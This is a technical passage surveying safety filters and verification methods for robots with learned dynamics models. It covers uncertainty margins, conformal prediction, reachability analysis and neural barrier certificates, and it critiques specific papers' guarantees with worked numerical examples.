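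The loss in return can be much larger on a harder task. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) studies safety filters built on a Koopman model, which describes the state with a longer list of features whose dynamics are approximately linear. The model is not a neural ODE, but the margin plays the same role. On a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, margins two to four times the original size cut the share of unsafe episodes from 80% to 0.1%. They also cut the average return from 2,546 to 318, because the robot stayed safe largely by moving slowly.

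A margin can also demand more than the actuators can deliver. Put the robot back on the conveyor belt that carries it towards the wall at 1 metre per second, and let u be its commanded speed away from the wall. With α = 5 and ε = 0.1, the filter requires

u ≥ 1.1 − 5p

If the motor's top speed is 1.05 metres per second, no command satisfies this condition within 1 centimetre of the wall. With ε = 0.5, no command satisfies it within 9 centimetres. A filter with slack would run the motor at full speed there, which may not be enough.

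Before training, Kushwaha and Biron divide the largest change that the actuators can make to the barrier in one step by the margin, and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. The check is crude, since it gives a warning both for a navigation task with a ratio of 1.38, which had no unsafe episodes, and for one with a ratio of 0.91, where 26% of episodes were unsafe. On the second task, the robot has to turn before it can push away from a wall, and margins up to eight times larger did not help because they only added slack.

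A better model does not make the actuators stronger either. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's tests, making a simulated quadrotor 5% heavier used up half of its spare thrust, and it fell below its minimum altitude in every episode of the three-dimensional tasks. The same happened when they replaced the Koopman model with the simulator's own equations for the original mass.

### The spread of an ensemble

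A designer can have the model estimate its own uncertainty at each state instead of guessing one ε for all states. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this with an ensemble of discrete-time networks. Each network predicts the change in state as a normal distribution whose mean has the control-affine form f̂(s) + ĝ(s)a and whose standard deviation σ(s) depends only on the state. The networks train on a million recorded transitions before reinforcement learning starts, and a filter then corrects the policy's actions during learning.

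The filter averages the networks' means and standard deviations, and imposes the barrier condition on

h(s + f̄(s) + ḡ(s)a − zσ̄(s))

where z sets the confidence level and the bars mark averages.

This margin has two weaknesses. First, σ̄ is the average noise that the networks predict, and it leaves out their disagreement. Suppose half the networks predict that the speed will rise by 0.3 metres per second and half that it will fall by 0.3, each with σ = 0.05. The average prediction is no change, and a margin of two standard deviations is 0.1, although every network predicts a change three times that size. Networks typically disagree like this in states with little data, where a margin matters most. In the example, adding the variance of the networks' mean predictions to the average predicted variance would raise the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.30.

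The second weakness is that the formula subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted state rather than from h. This is cautious only if a lower state is more dangerous, as with distance from a wall. For a speed limit of 2 metres per second, the natural barrier is h = 2 − v. If the predicted speed is 1.95 and the margin is 0.1, the worst-case speed is 2.05, where h is −0.05. The formula instead evaluates h at 1.85, which gives 0.15 and is more lenient than using no margin. Evaluating h at the worst state in the uncertainty interval would fix this.

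Narava and colleagues trained three simulated robots (a hopper, a walker and a running "half-cheetah") under speed limits for a million steps with five random seeds, and compared CAPSULE with three methods that limit expected cost. CAPSULE had fewer violations on all three robots and earned comparable rewards. But those methods had no filter, and no experiment tested CAPSULE without its uncertainty term, so the improvement may come from the filter alone.

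### The largest error so far

A third option is to measure the model's error while the policy runs. Hu and colleagues do this for the neural ODE of their surgical robot. At each step they compare the predicted rate of change with a finite difference, meaning the change between consecutive recorded states divided by the time between them. The largest discrepancy in a run becomes E, and the filter requires

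∇b · (f̂ + ĝa) − |∇b|E + γb ≥ 0

for the barrier b. They also record the largest error in the predicted next state, and require the inequality to hold at every state within that distance of the current one.

The second allowance adds little independent information. In every reported setting, the state error is almost exactly a tenth of the rate error, as expected if both measure the same mistake over a 0.1-second step.

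Two of the three policies still had collisions with the filter on, although the theorem states that the filter keeps the robot safe if it starts safe. The proof assumes that the error never exceeds E as long as the robot stays near the demonstrations, but E is only the largest error seen so far, and later errors could be larger.

The error depends on the policy and on whether the filter is on, so E has to be measured in runs with the same policy and the filter on. On the needle-reaching task with a cylindrical no-go zone, the margins for the path follower and the reinforcement learning policy would differ by a factor of 40.

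Model error may not explain every collision. Collisions were more frequent around cylinders than spheres, and the cylinder's barrier is a smooth approximation to the maximum of two functions. The most common approximation of this kind lies slightly above the true maximum, which would make some points just inside the cylinder look safe.

Suppose an engineer has recorded the model's error on 20 runs, and a new run is exchangeable with them, meaning that every order of the 21 runs is equally likely. The probability that the new run's error exceeds the largest of the previous 20 is then 1/21, or about 5%.

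### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction generalises this argument from the largest error to any chosen quantile. The engineer collects n errors that the model made on data it did not train on, sorts them, and picks a target coverage c. The bound is the error at position

c(n + 1), rounded up

With 19 errors and a target of 90%, the bound is the 18th smallest error. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 90%. This holds for any error distribution and any model quality, although a bad model gets a wide interval. With only eight errors, the formula gives the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so the bound is infinite.

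The exchangeability assumption often fails in use, because the controller rarely behaves like the one that produced the calibration data. Kushwaha and Biron set their margins to cover 95% of errors under the policy that collected the data. Coverage was 94% to 96% on new episodes of that policy, but it fell as low as 3% for the quadrotors under policies trained with reinforcement learning.

They traced this to the feedback problem that hid the motor's effect in the cart's log. The policy that collected the data had added so little noise to its actions that only about 3% of the variation in the inputs was independent of the state. The model's estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so the last estimate had the wrong sign.

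Recalibrating the margins on the new policy's data restored the coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large. The actuators were then too weak to satisfy the altitude constraints reliably. Collecting new data with much more noise in the actions worked better and raised the median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%. A margin can absorb moderate model error, but it is a poor substitute for a model that accurately predicts the motors' effects.

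### Giving recent errors more weight

If conditions change gradually, recent errors are a better guide than old ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each past error a fixed weight. A common choice is ρ for the newest error, ρ² for the one before it, and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. The next error, which is still unknown, gets a weight of 1 and is treated as infinite. The bound is the smallest error for which the errors up to and including it carry at least the target share of the total weight.

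Suppose the wind is rising and a drone's model has made five errors in predicted acceleration. With ρ = 0.8, the calculation is:

| Error (m/s²), oldest first | Weight | Share of all weights | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Next error, unknown | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

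The errors are already in order of size. For a target of 60%, the running total of the weights first reaches 0.60 at the fifth error, so the bound is 0.09. With equal weights, the bound would be the fourth smallest error, 0.06, which is too low if the wind keeps rising.

For a target of 80%, the weighted bound is infinite because the five errors make up only 73% of the total weight. Low weights have a similar effect to a smaller sample. Even with unlimited data, the unknown error makes up 1 − ρ of the total weight, so a finite bound at a 90% target requires ρ to be at least 0.9.

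In simulations with a 90% coverage target, Barber and colleagues found that weighting with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage from 83.5% to 88.4% when the data changed abruptly, and from 83.8% to 88.8% when they drifted. The intervals became about 15% wider.

Weighting reduces the loss of coverage but does not remove it. The theorem guarantees the target coverage minus a weighted sum, in which each old error contributes according to how much its distribution differs from the new one's. Suppose a controller stores 120 errors, one second of data, with ρ = 0.99, and a sudden gust arrived half a second ago. The errors from before the gust hold 35% of the weight, so if the errors are independent, the theorem guarantees only 55% coverage for a 90% target.

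Another approach adjusts the margin directly. On the two walking and running tasks, where better data was not enough, Kushwaha and Biron raise the margin by 0.95 units whenever an error exceeds it and lower it by 0.05 units otherwise. The two changes balance when one error in twenty exceeds the margin. With a fixed margin, the walker broke its speed limit on 31.9% of steps and the half-cheetah on 72.3%. With the adaptive margin, these rates fell to 2.4% and 0.0%.

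*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses adaptive conformal inference to decide when a filter should switch from the normal policy to a backup. The guarantee applies to the long-run average rate of actions that the learned safety function classifies as unsafe, so an individual run can still go badly even when the average is good.

### Three loops at three speeds

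Neural Barriers, by Pan and colleagues, combines a neural ODE with weighted conformal prediction while a robot is moving. Three processes run at the same time:

- About twice a second, a newly trained residual network d̂(x) replaces the old one.
- Ten times a second, conformal prediction computes a bound D on the error in d̂.
- A hundred times a second, a safety filter solves its optimisation with the latest d̂ and D.

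The filter assumes that each component of the true residual lies within D of the network's prediction, and it requires the stacked barrier condition to hold for the worst residual in that range. Because the network always lags behind the latest conditions, the faster conformal loop is meant to widen the margin until a better network is available.

Each new network starts with an empty calibration set, so its errors are measured only on data it has never seen. This is good statistical practice, but it leaves little data. On the real drone, the first recalculation after an update uses about 12 errors, and with equal weights the 90% bound is the largest of them.

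### The simulations

Pan and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot whose input is its acceleration. The target path was a circle with a 2-metre radius around the centre of a spherical obstacle with a 3-metre radius, so the whole path lay inside the obstacle and only the filter kept the robot out. An unknown force pulled the robot towards the centre, pushed it away, or alternated between the two. A second layout had several obstacles.

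They set the target coverage to 60%, because a higher target made the robot too cautious at the start. The adaptive baselines assume that the residual is a known matrix times an unknown constant vector, which they estimate in flight. The table shows the results for one obstacle and the alternating force, averaged over ten trials:

| Controller | Time in violation | Average distance from obstacle | Coverage |
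|---|---|---|---|
| Robust filter without learning | 0% | 1.59 m | 100% |
| Adaptive filter, tuned | 42.5% | 0.28 m | not applicable |
| Adaptive filter, constant matrix | 46.7% | 0.11 m | not applicable |
| Neural Barriers, learning online | 0% | 0.36 m | 63.9% |
| Neural Barriers, trained in advance | 0% | 0.16 m | 70.1% |

Neural Barriers had no violations in either layout or under any of the three forces. Coverage ranged from 57% to 82%, close to the target or above it, although it was too low for about the first ten seconds. The robust filter was just as safe but kept the robot more than four times as far away as the online version did.

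The comparison with the adaptive filters is less one-sided than it looks in the table. The filters assume a constant vector, which does not hold under an alternating force. With one obstacle and a steady force, the tuned filter had no violations either. However, it needed tuning for each case and a matrix that already described the form of the force, whereas Neural Barriers used the same settings throughout.

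### The quadrotor in the wind

On hardware, the quadrotor flew its figure-eight for 150 seconds while three fans blew air at 7.6 metres per second across its path. It had to stay at least 1 metre from the centres of two obstacles. Pan and colleagues raised the target coverage to 90% and flew each controller five times:

| Controller | Time in violation | Lowest h, average of five flights | Average distance from boundary |
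|---|---|---|---|
| Robust filter without learning | 0.06% | 0.02 | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive filter, state-dependent matrix | 53.14% | −0.11 | 0.06 m |
| Adaptive filter, constant matrix | 53.01% | −0.14 | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, online, first training after 4 s | 1.43% | −0.23 | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, online, first training after 20 s | 0.38% | −0.01 | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, trained on one 150 s flight | 0.41% | −0.03 | 0.14 m |
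| Neural Barriers, trained on two 150 s flights | 1.38% | −0.05 | 0.12 m |

All four versions of Neural Barriers entered the forbidden zone, for about 0.6 to 2 seconds per flight. The adaptive filters spent about 80 seconds there, and the robust filter about 0.1 seconds. Neural Barriers flew closer to the obstacles than the robust filter did, and so had more violations.

The lowest values of h show how far the drone crossed the safety boundary, which the percentages do not. If h is the squared distance minus 1, as in the simulations, then −0.23 means that the drone came about 12 centimetres too close. With the adaptive filters, the drone spent half the flight just inside the boundary but came at most 6 to 7 centimetres too close. Waiting 20 seconds before the first training reduced the intrusion to about half a centimetre.

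Adding a second flight of training data brought the drone closer to the obstacles and raised the time in violation from 0.41% to 1.38%. With five flights per condition, this difference could be due to chance.

### From one step to a whole flight

Pan and colleagues say their method guarantees safety at all times with at least the chosen probability. The conformal bound supports only the weaker claim that the error at any one step stays within D with that probability.

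A second of flight contains 100 control steps, and the model's errors at nearby steps are correlated because wind lasts longer than a hundredth of a second. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 stay within a 90% bound would be 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.00003. But if the model is badly wrong for one full second in every ten and accurate the rest of the time, coverage is still 90% and most seconds have no misses. The misses then occur at 100 consecutive steps, with errors in the same direction that add up.

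The 90% is also an average over all situations. If the drone spends a tenth of its time close to an obstacle, every miss could happen there.

A stricter bound for each step could cover the whole flight. A 150-second flight has 15,000 steps, so to keep the total probability of a miss below 10%, whatever the dependence between steps, each step may miss with a probability of at most 1 in 150,000. A finite bound at that level needs at least 149,999 past errors, or 21 minutes of data at 120 samples per second, all collected with the same network and in the same wind. The drone's calibration buffer holds only one second of data. Kushwaha and Biron ran into the same limit on their Safe-Control-Gym tasks, where the margin would have had to be infinite.

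Scoring each flight by its largest error, much as Hu and colleagues score their runs, avoids this calculation. Nine past flights would give a 90% bound on the error throughout the tenth. But each flight supplies only one score, and the network has to stay fixed between flights, which defeats the purpose of learning while flying.

Pan and colleagues also state that coverage is at least the target. They omit the coverage loss that Barber and colleagues subtract from the target when conditions change, even though changing conditions are the reason for using weights.

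### Measuring an error nobody can see

Scoring the network requires the true residual, which no sensor measures. Pan and colleagues approximate it with a finite difference, dividing the observed change in state by the time step and subtracting the rate that the known model predicts. This approximation is nearly perfect in simulation, where exact states are available every hundredth of a second, so the good coverage there does not test it.

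Sensor noise makes the residual much harder to measure on the drone. Readings are a 120th of a second apart, so a velocity error of 1 centimetre per second becomes an acceleration error of about 1.7 metres per second squared. Pan and colleagues therefore smooth both the measured residual and the prediction with a Kalman filter, which blends noisy readings over time. Smoothing also delays and flattens a sudden change, so the margin may be slow to widen when a gust arrives.

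The paper's second method avoids finite differences by applying conformal prediction to the error q in the predicted state. Theorem 2 then converts this into a bound on the rate error, which is the earlier bound of 2q + L/2 plus the small extra term. Here, L limits how quickly the rate error can change.

Its window of one time unit requires a single prediction at least that long. But the algorithm calculates q from predictions that restart at every sample and last a hundredth of a second, so errors have almost no time to build up.

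For example, suppose a constant force accelerates the robot by 0.1 metres per second squared, and the network predicts zero everywhere. After a hundredth of a second, the predicted velocity is off by 0.001 metres per second. Neither the force nor the prediction changes, so L and the extra term are zero and the theorem's formula gives 0.002. The true error in acceleration is 0.1, which is 50 times larger.

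In the experiments, the formula's L/2 term was so large that it hid this problem and made the margin too large. With the alternating force and online learning, coverage reached 97%, and the robot stayed 2.62 metres from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.59 metres for the robust filter without learning.

Matching the window to the prediction would fix both faults. Over a single step of length Δt, the bound is roughly q/Δt + LΔt/2. This gives exactly 0.1 for the constant force. With L = 10, it gives 0.15, whereas the theorem's formula gives 5. But dividing q by Δt amplifies sensor noise as a finite difference does, which is the problem the second method was meant to avoid.

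The proof also attributes the whole state error to the residual, leaving out the error that arises because the known model predicts different rates at the predicted and true states. This omitted term is negligible over a single short step but may not be over a full time unit.

### Why 60% coverage was enough in simulation

At 60% coverage, the model error exceeded its bound about every second or third step, yet the simulated robot never entered the obstacle. Kushwaha and Biron offer a partial explanation. They prove that the barrier condition fails only if the error exceeds the margin plus the surplus, which is the amount by which the chosen input already exceeds what the filter requires. Far from an obstacle, the surplus is large, so an error above the bound has no effect. On their quadrotor tasks, at most 3% of steps were close enough to a constraint for such an error to matter, and the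 condition failed on at most 0.1% of steps.

That may help with several obstacles, but it can't explain the result of the single-obstacle test. The target path lay inside the obstacle, so the filter was pushing against the boundary almost all the time.

A better explanation is that the filter's margin was much wider than the 60% suggests. Take a robot at distance p from a wall, approaching at speed v, with the constants of 3 per second that Pan and colleagues used. Without a margin, the stacked condition is

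a ≤ 9p − 6v

Their filter applies the same bound D to every component of the state's rate of change. It therefore allows for an error of D in the acceleration and another error of D in the approach speed, which the condition multiplies by 6. The limit becomes

a ≤ 9p − 6v − 7D

But the rate of change of position is the velocity, by definition, and the simulated forces affected only the acceleration, so the filter could tolerate an acceleration error of almost 7D. If the errors are normally distributed, a bound that holds for 60% of them lies at 0.84 standard deviations. Seven times that is 5.9 standard deviations, which an error would almost never exceed. Many of the recorded misses were also harmless because they pointed away from the obstacle or along its surface.

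The real drone had the same kind of filter and a 90% target, yet it still entered the forbidden zone, so the cause is probably something that D does not represent. The filter treats the drone as able to accelerate in any direction on command, but Pan and colleagues (2025) note that a real quadrotor cannot follow the resulting path exactly. This tracking error depends on the command, while the residual network takes only the state as input. The stacked condition also contains the network's slope, which the filter treats as exact however wide the interval is.

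## Can a guarantee be proved for the real system?

A robust margin protects the real system only if ε is an upper bound on the model error. Conformal intervals provide such a bound with a chosen probability, but a proof requires a bound that always holds.

Papers use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The condition holds at sampled states | Evaluating it at those states |
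| The condition holds at every state of the learned model | Bounding the network's output over whole regions |
| The condition holds for the real system | The same bounds, plus a margin that covers the model error everywhere |

A penalty of zero in NLBAC, for example, shows only that the model's predictions satisfy the condition at the sampled states.

### From samples to every state

If a policy stays safe from 10 million random starting states, the share of starting states that fail is below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. That share may still be above zero, and the robot's usual route can pass through a small region of failing states.

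One way to prove the condition between samples is to require that it hold with a margin at each sample. If the condition's value changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within r of a sample, a margin of Lr at every sample proves the condition everywhere. For a learned model, a computer can evaluate as many samples as needed.

Another way is to bound the network's output over a whole box of states by passing the box's limits through the layers. A ReLU, a common network unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) proves that boxes computed this way always contain the network's true output.

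These boxes are often much too large. One example is a discrete model of the robot, p(next) = p − 0.1u, with the policy u = p and starting distances of 1 to 2 metres. After one step, the true distances lie between 0.9 and 1.8 metres. Box arithmetic gives 0.8 to 1.9 metres, because it subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance and the lowest speed from the longest. No real state combines these values, since the robot drives fastest when it is furthest away. The computed width grows by 10% per step, while the true width shrinks by 10%, and after six steps the box extends past the wall.

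A zonotope is a set that preserves such links. It represents the distance as 1.5 + 0.5z, where z ranges from −1 to 1. The speed has the same form with the same z, so the next distance is 1.35 + 0.45z, which ranges from exactly 0.9 to 1.8.

ReLUs make this harder when their input can be positive or negative within the region. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), exact sets become more complex with every such unit. A simpler enclosure is still valid but looser.

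With a neural ODE, the proof must also cover the time between steps. A verifier can guess a box, bound the rates of change over it, and check that no state could leave it during the step. For dp/dt = −p and starting distances of 1 to 2 metres, the verifier could try the box from 0.8 to 2 metres. Within that box, the robot approaches the wall at no more than 2 metres per second, so it moves at most 0.2 metres in a tenth of a second and stays inside the box. This argument holds at every instant of the step and involves no solver error.

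Repeating the calculation step by step gives the set of all states the model can reach at each time, called the reachable set. If no reachable set overlaps an unsafe region, the model is safe throughout the period calculated. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists CORA and JuliaReach as established reachability packages that now also handle neural networks.

### Proofs over a fixed number of steps

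Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained policies together with proofs of this kind. Their dynamics models are small discrete-time ReLU networks, not neural ODEs. Training extends the proof one step at a time and penalises the policy whenever a computed box overlaps an unsafe region. If one policy can't cover every starting state, the method trains others for the rest.

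| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Steps proved for the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles by car | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The quadrotor models use steps of 0.02 seconds, so these proofs cover 1 second of flight in two dimensions and 0.3 seconds in three. Tests from 10 million sampled starting states found no violations over full 500-step episodes, but beyond the proved horizon the evidence for safety comes only from these samples. A short proof for a baseline doesn't mean its policy was unsafe, because the computed boxes may have been too loose. In lane following, the verified policy earned a reward of 214, compared with 383 for the best baseline. Rewards were closer on the other tasks.

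The proofs assume that the network matches the system exactly. Wu and colleagues replace the equations of the cars and quadrotors with networks of two hidden layers, each with 6 to 16 units, and give no bound on the difference between the networks and the equations. Their proof therefore applies to the learned model and does not guarantee anything about the system it approximates.

*On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also proves a property of the model. Its method adjusts a neural ODE's parameters or inputs so that the ODE's own trajectories stay in a chosen set. This is useful when the neural ODE generates a path or acts as the controller. If the neural ODE is the dynamics model, however, the method only stops it from predicting collisions, and the robot can still collide.

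### A loss of zero as a proof

A barrier proof covers all future time, but its conditions have to hold at every relevant state. The usual method trains a barrier network on samples and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that either finds a state that violates the conditions or proves that none exists. The method adds any violating state to the training data and repeats the cycle. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one such method stops providing guarantees as the number of dimensions grows.

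Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, put the verifier inside the training loop. With h negative in unsafe states, as before, the loss has three parts:

- the upper bound on h over the unsafe region, if it is not below zero
- the lower bound on h over the starting region, if it is below zero
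- the lower bound on dh/dt wherever h = 0, if it is not above zero

The program computes these bounds with zonotopes, so each part of the loss covers a whole region instead of sampled points. If the total loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold and the system is safe. The third part takes the most work because the boundary h = 0 moves whenever training changes the network. At each iteration, the program splits the state space into pieces, discards those it can prove contain no boundary points, and bounds ∇h · F over the rest.

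The new method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, with average times from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On an eight-dimensional linear system, FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in 80% of runs and took 48 seconds, compared with 1 second for the new method. FOSSIL was faster on a two-dimensional system with exponential terms, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for the new method.

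All 13 benchmarks have known equations. The method only needs bounds on F over each piece, so the learned model F̂ could replace F, but that would prove safety only for the model. A proof for the real system would require dh/dt under the model to exceed ‖∇h‖ε on the boundary, where ε is a trustworthy bound on the model error.

### From data points to a bound everywhere

Suppose an engineer measures a model's error in the predicted rate at points 0.1 apart and finds at most 0.02, and the error function F − F̂ has a Lipschitz constant of 2. No state is more than 0.05 from a measured point, so the error everywhere is at most

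0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12

This is the lowest bound these facts allow, because an error of 0.02 at two neighbouring points could rise to 0.12 halfway between them. Sensor noise adds to it. If each measured rate may be wrong by 0.03, the bound becomes 0.15. With noise included, the earlier bound for states away from the data becomes

ε ≤ e + ν + Lr

where e is the largest measured error, ν is the bound on the noise, L is the Lipschitz constant of F − F̂ and r is the greatest distance to a measured point. More data reduces r, but only a better model reduces e.

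For the robot and the wall, a margin of 0.12 metres per second with α = 5 keeps the robot only 2.4 centimetres farther from the wall on a level floor. With more variables, collecting the data becomes difficult. The figures in the table are based on a range of 1 for each variable and a regular grid of points.

| Dimensions | Points at a spacing of 0.1 | Error bound at that spacing | Points needed for a bound of 0.12 |
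|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.16 | 225 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.19 | 5,832 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.26 | 244 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 0.37 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Inputs count as dimensions too. A planar quadrotor has six state variables and two inputs, so a bound of 0.12 requires 500 billion points, or about 160 years of flight at 100 samples per second.

The grid must also include states near the danger, which the robot can't visit safely until it has the guarantee. The robot can extend its data gradually, in small steps of up to 0.05, because the bound of 0.12 still holds that far beyond the last measured point.

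A proof based on reachable sets also carries over to the real system if the model is reachset-conformant. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) defines this as the model's reachable set containing every output of the real system at every step. An engineer can make a model conformant by enlarging the sets. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) enlarges the sets for a network that imitates a safety filter, using a bound on how far two trajectories can drift apart.

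For a dynamics model, the earlier formula for prediction error gives the amount by which each set has to grow. With ε = 0.12 and a network Lipschitz constant of 1 per second, that amount is 0.21 after one second, and it rises to 3.5 if the constant is 5. The fixed obstacles for Wu and colleagues' planar quadrotor all lie within a space about two units wide, so even growth of 0.21 could make a proof fail. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction to widen the sets, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

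### A proof for an unknown system

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, take this argument all the way to the real system. One network learns the vector field from sampled states, inputs and rates. A second learns a Lyapunov function V together with a controller. An SMT solver then checks that, outside a small region around the goal,

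∇V · F̂ < −b, where b > M[e + (L_F + L_F̂)r]

Here M bounds the length of ∇V, and L_F and L_F̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the true and learned vector fields. The margin b covers the largest possible effect of the model error, so V also decreases in the real system. The system therefore stays inside any region where it starts and V is below a fixed value, as long as the region lies within the area checked. If the region contains no unsafe state, the stability proof also proves safety.

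For a unicycle following a path, e is 0.007, r is 0.0001, L_F is 45, L_F̂ is 108 and M is 4.43. The right-hand side of the second inequality is then 0.099, just below the chosen b of 0.1.

The value of r seems too small for any practical data set. The unicycle's states and inputs fill a volume of about 20, and a ball of radius 0.0001 has a volume of 4.2 × 10⁻¹², so at least 4.8 trillion samples are needed to put every point within that distance of a sample. Sampling only the inputs that the final controller uses would still require at least 64 million. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million points for a simpler two-dimensional system without an input, but do not state how many they used to check the unicycle model.

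The proof also assumes that the engineer knows L_F and the system's linear approximation at the goal. The approximation is necessary because V stops changing at the goal, so it cannot decrease by a fixed margin there. In the unicycle and pendulum experiments, Zhou and colleagues calculated L_F from the true equations, even though the method is supposed to work without them. They acknowledge that their data are noise-free and their systems small. The learned Lyapunov functions were still valid when the researchers tested them on the true dynamics.

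*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) reduces the number of samples needed by sampling more densely only where the proof fails. It certifies two- and three-dimensional systems with a few thousand samples, in the best case less than 0.01% as many as an earlier method used. It still assumes the Lipschitz constants are known.

### When the engineer knows every possible term

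The method in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs very little data and no Lipschitz constant, but it requires a dictionary, which is a list of functions that includes every term in the true equations, so that only the coefficients are unknown.

Suppose the dictionary contains x and x², so that x(next) = ax + bx². If the logged states are 1, 0.8 and 0.656, then a + b = 0.8 and 0.8a + 0.64b = 0.656. The only solution is a = 0.9 and b = −0.1, so three readings determine the system everywhere and leave no model error.

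This works only if the dictionary is complete and the readings are exact. If the true system is x(next) = 0.9x − 0.1x³, the log is 1, 0.8, 0.6688. The same dictionary fits this log exactly with a = 0.98 and b = −0.18, but it predicts 1.24 after x = 2, where the true value is 1. Noise also distorts the fit, and in the first log an error of 0.01 in the last reading changes b by 0.06, more than half its size.

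The barrier condition in this paper is looser than usual. A conventional certificate of this type requires that h never decrease along a trajectory. A k-inductive certificate allows h to decrease by up to δ in one step, provided that after k steps it is at least as high as it was at the start. If h starts at or above zero, it is therefore at or above zero again every k steps and never falls below −(k − 1)δ in between. If h is below that value at every unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

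Wooding and colleagues tested the method on three simulated two-dimensional systems, with trajectories of five to seven points. SMT solvers verified a certificate for each system. The solvers also found that these certificates fail the conventional condition, though other functions might satisfy it.

The proof also does not fully cover the most complex example. The theorem assumes that the system never leaves the region checked, which here is a square from −2 to 2 in both variables. Under the paper's equations, a system that starts at (1, −1.5), inside the starting region, leaves the square within a few seconds, and the certificate covers it only until then.

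A neural ODE cannot use this shortcut. Its network approximates F instead of identifying it exactly, so some model error always remains.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A certificate covers only the obstacles it was computed for. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle a new obstacle by drawing a box around it and repairing the certificate only inside that box. The old certificate and policy still apply outside the box, and a separate check ensures that the two certificates are compatible where the system crosses between them.

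The repair first changes only the last layer of the barrier network. The conditions are then linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can solve them on a grid, with Lipschitz margins covering the states between grid points. If no solution exists, the repair also adjusts the policy, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles one after another to each of four simulated benchmarks, and the repair succeeded every time. On one benchmark, the first repair took 68 seconds, compared with 1,516 for retraining from scratch. The second took 14 seconds, while retraining did not finish within two hours. The first repair for a pendulum took 932 seconds. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times matches the average for the three first-obstacle cases in which retraining finished, where speed-ups ranged from 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles,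 the average reward was 16.2% lower. The robot would have to wait somewhere safe during each repair.

This method repairs the certificate when the environment changes but the dynamics stay the same. A heavier payload or a wet floor changes the dynamics and can invalidate the old certificate everywhere, so the repair can't be limited to a small box. The Lipschitz margins also come from the known system, so with a learned model they would need an allowance for model error.

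### Where does the Lipschitz constant come from?

The main objection to these proofs is that an engineer who assumes a value for L_F has only replaced one unknown with another.

Physical knowledge can justify a value for the Lipschitz constant. If a building standard limits how quickly a floor's slope may change, the engineer can calculate how quickly the slope's effect on the robot can change. A residual model also helps, because the engineer needs a Lipschitz constant only for the part that the physical model leaves out. If that lowers the constant in the example from 2 to 0.5, the bound falls from 0.12 to 0.045. But no finite constant covers an abrupt jump in the dynamics, such as at the edge of a patch of ice.

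Engineers can also estimate the constant from data. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) includes an algorithm for this and uses the result to set a margin for unseen data. The simplest estimate, the steepest slope between any two samples, is never higher than the true constant and may be lower, which makes the bound too small to be safe. In the example, errors between −0.02 and 0.02 at points 0.1 apart give a slope of at most 0.4, although the true constant is 2. The bound would then be 0.04 instead of 0.12. Closer samples reveal steeper slopes but also magnify noise. If two rates are measured 0.001 apart and each may be wrong by 0.03, the slope between them may be wrong by 60.

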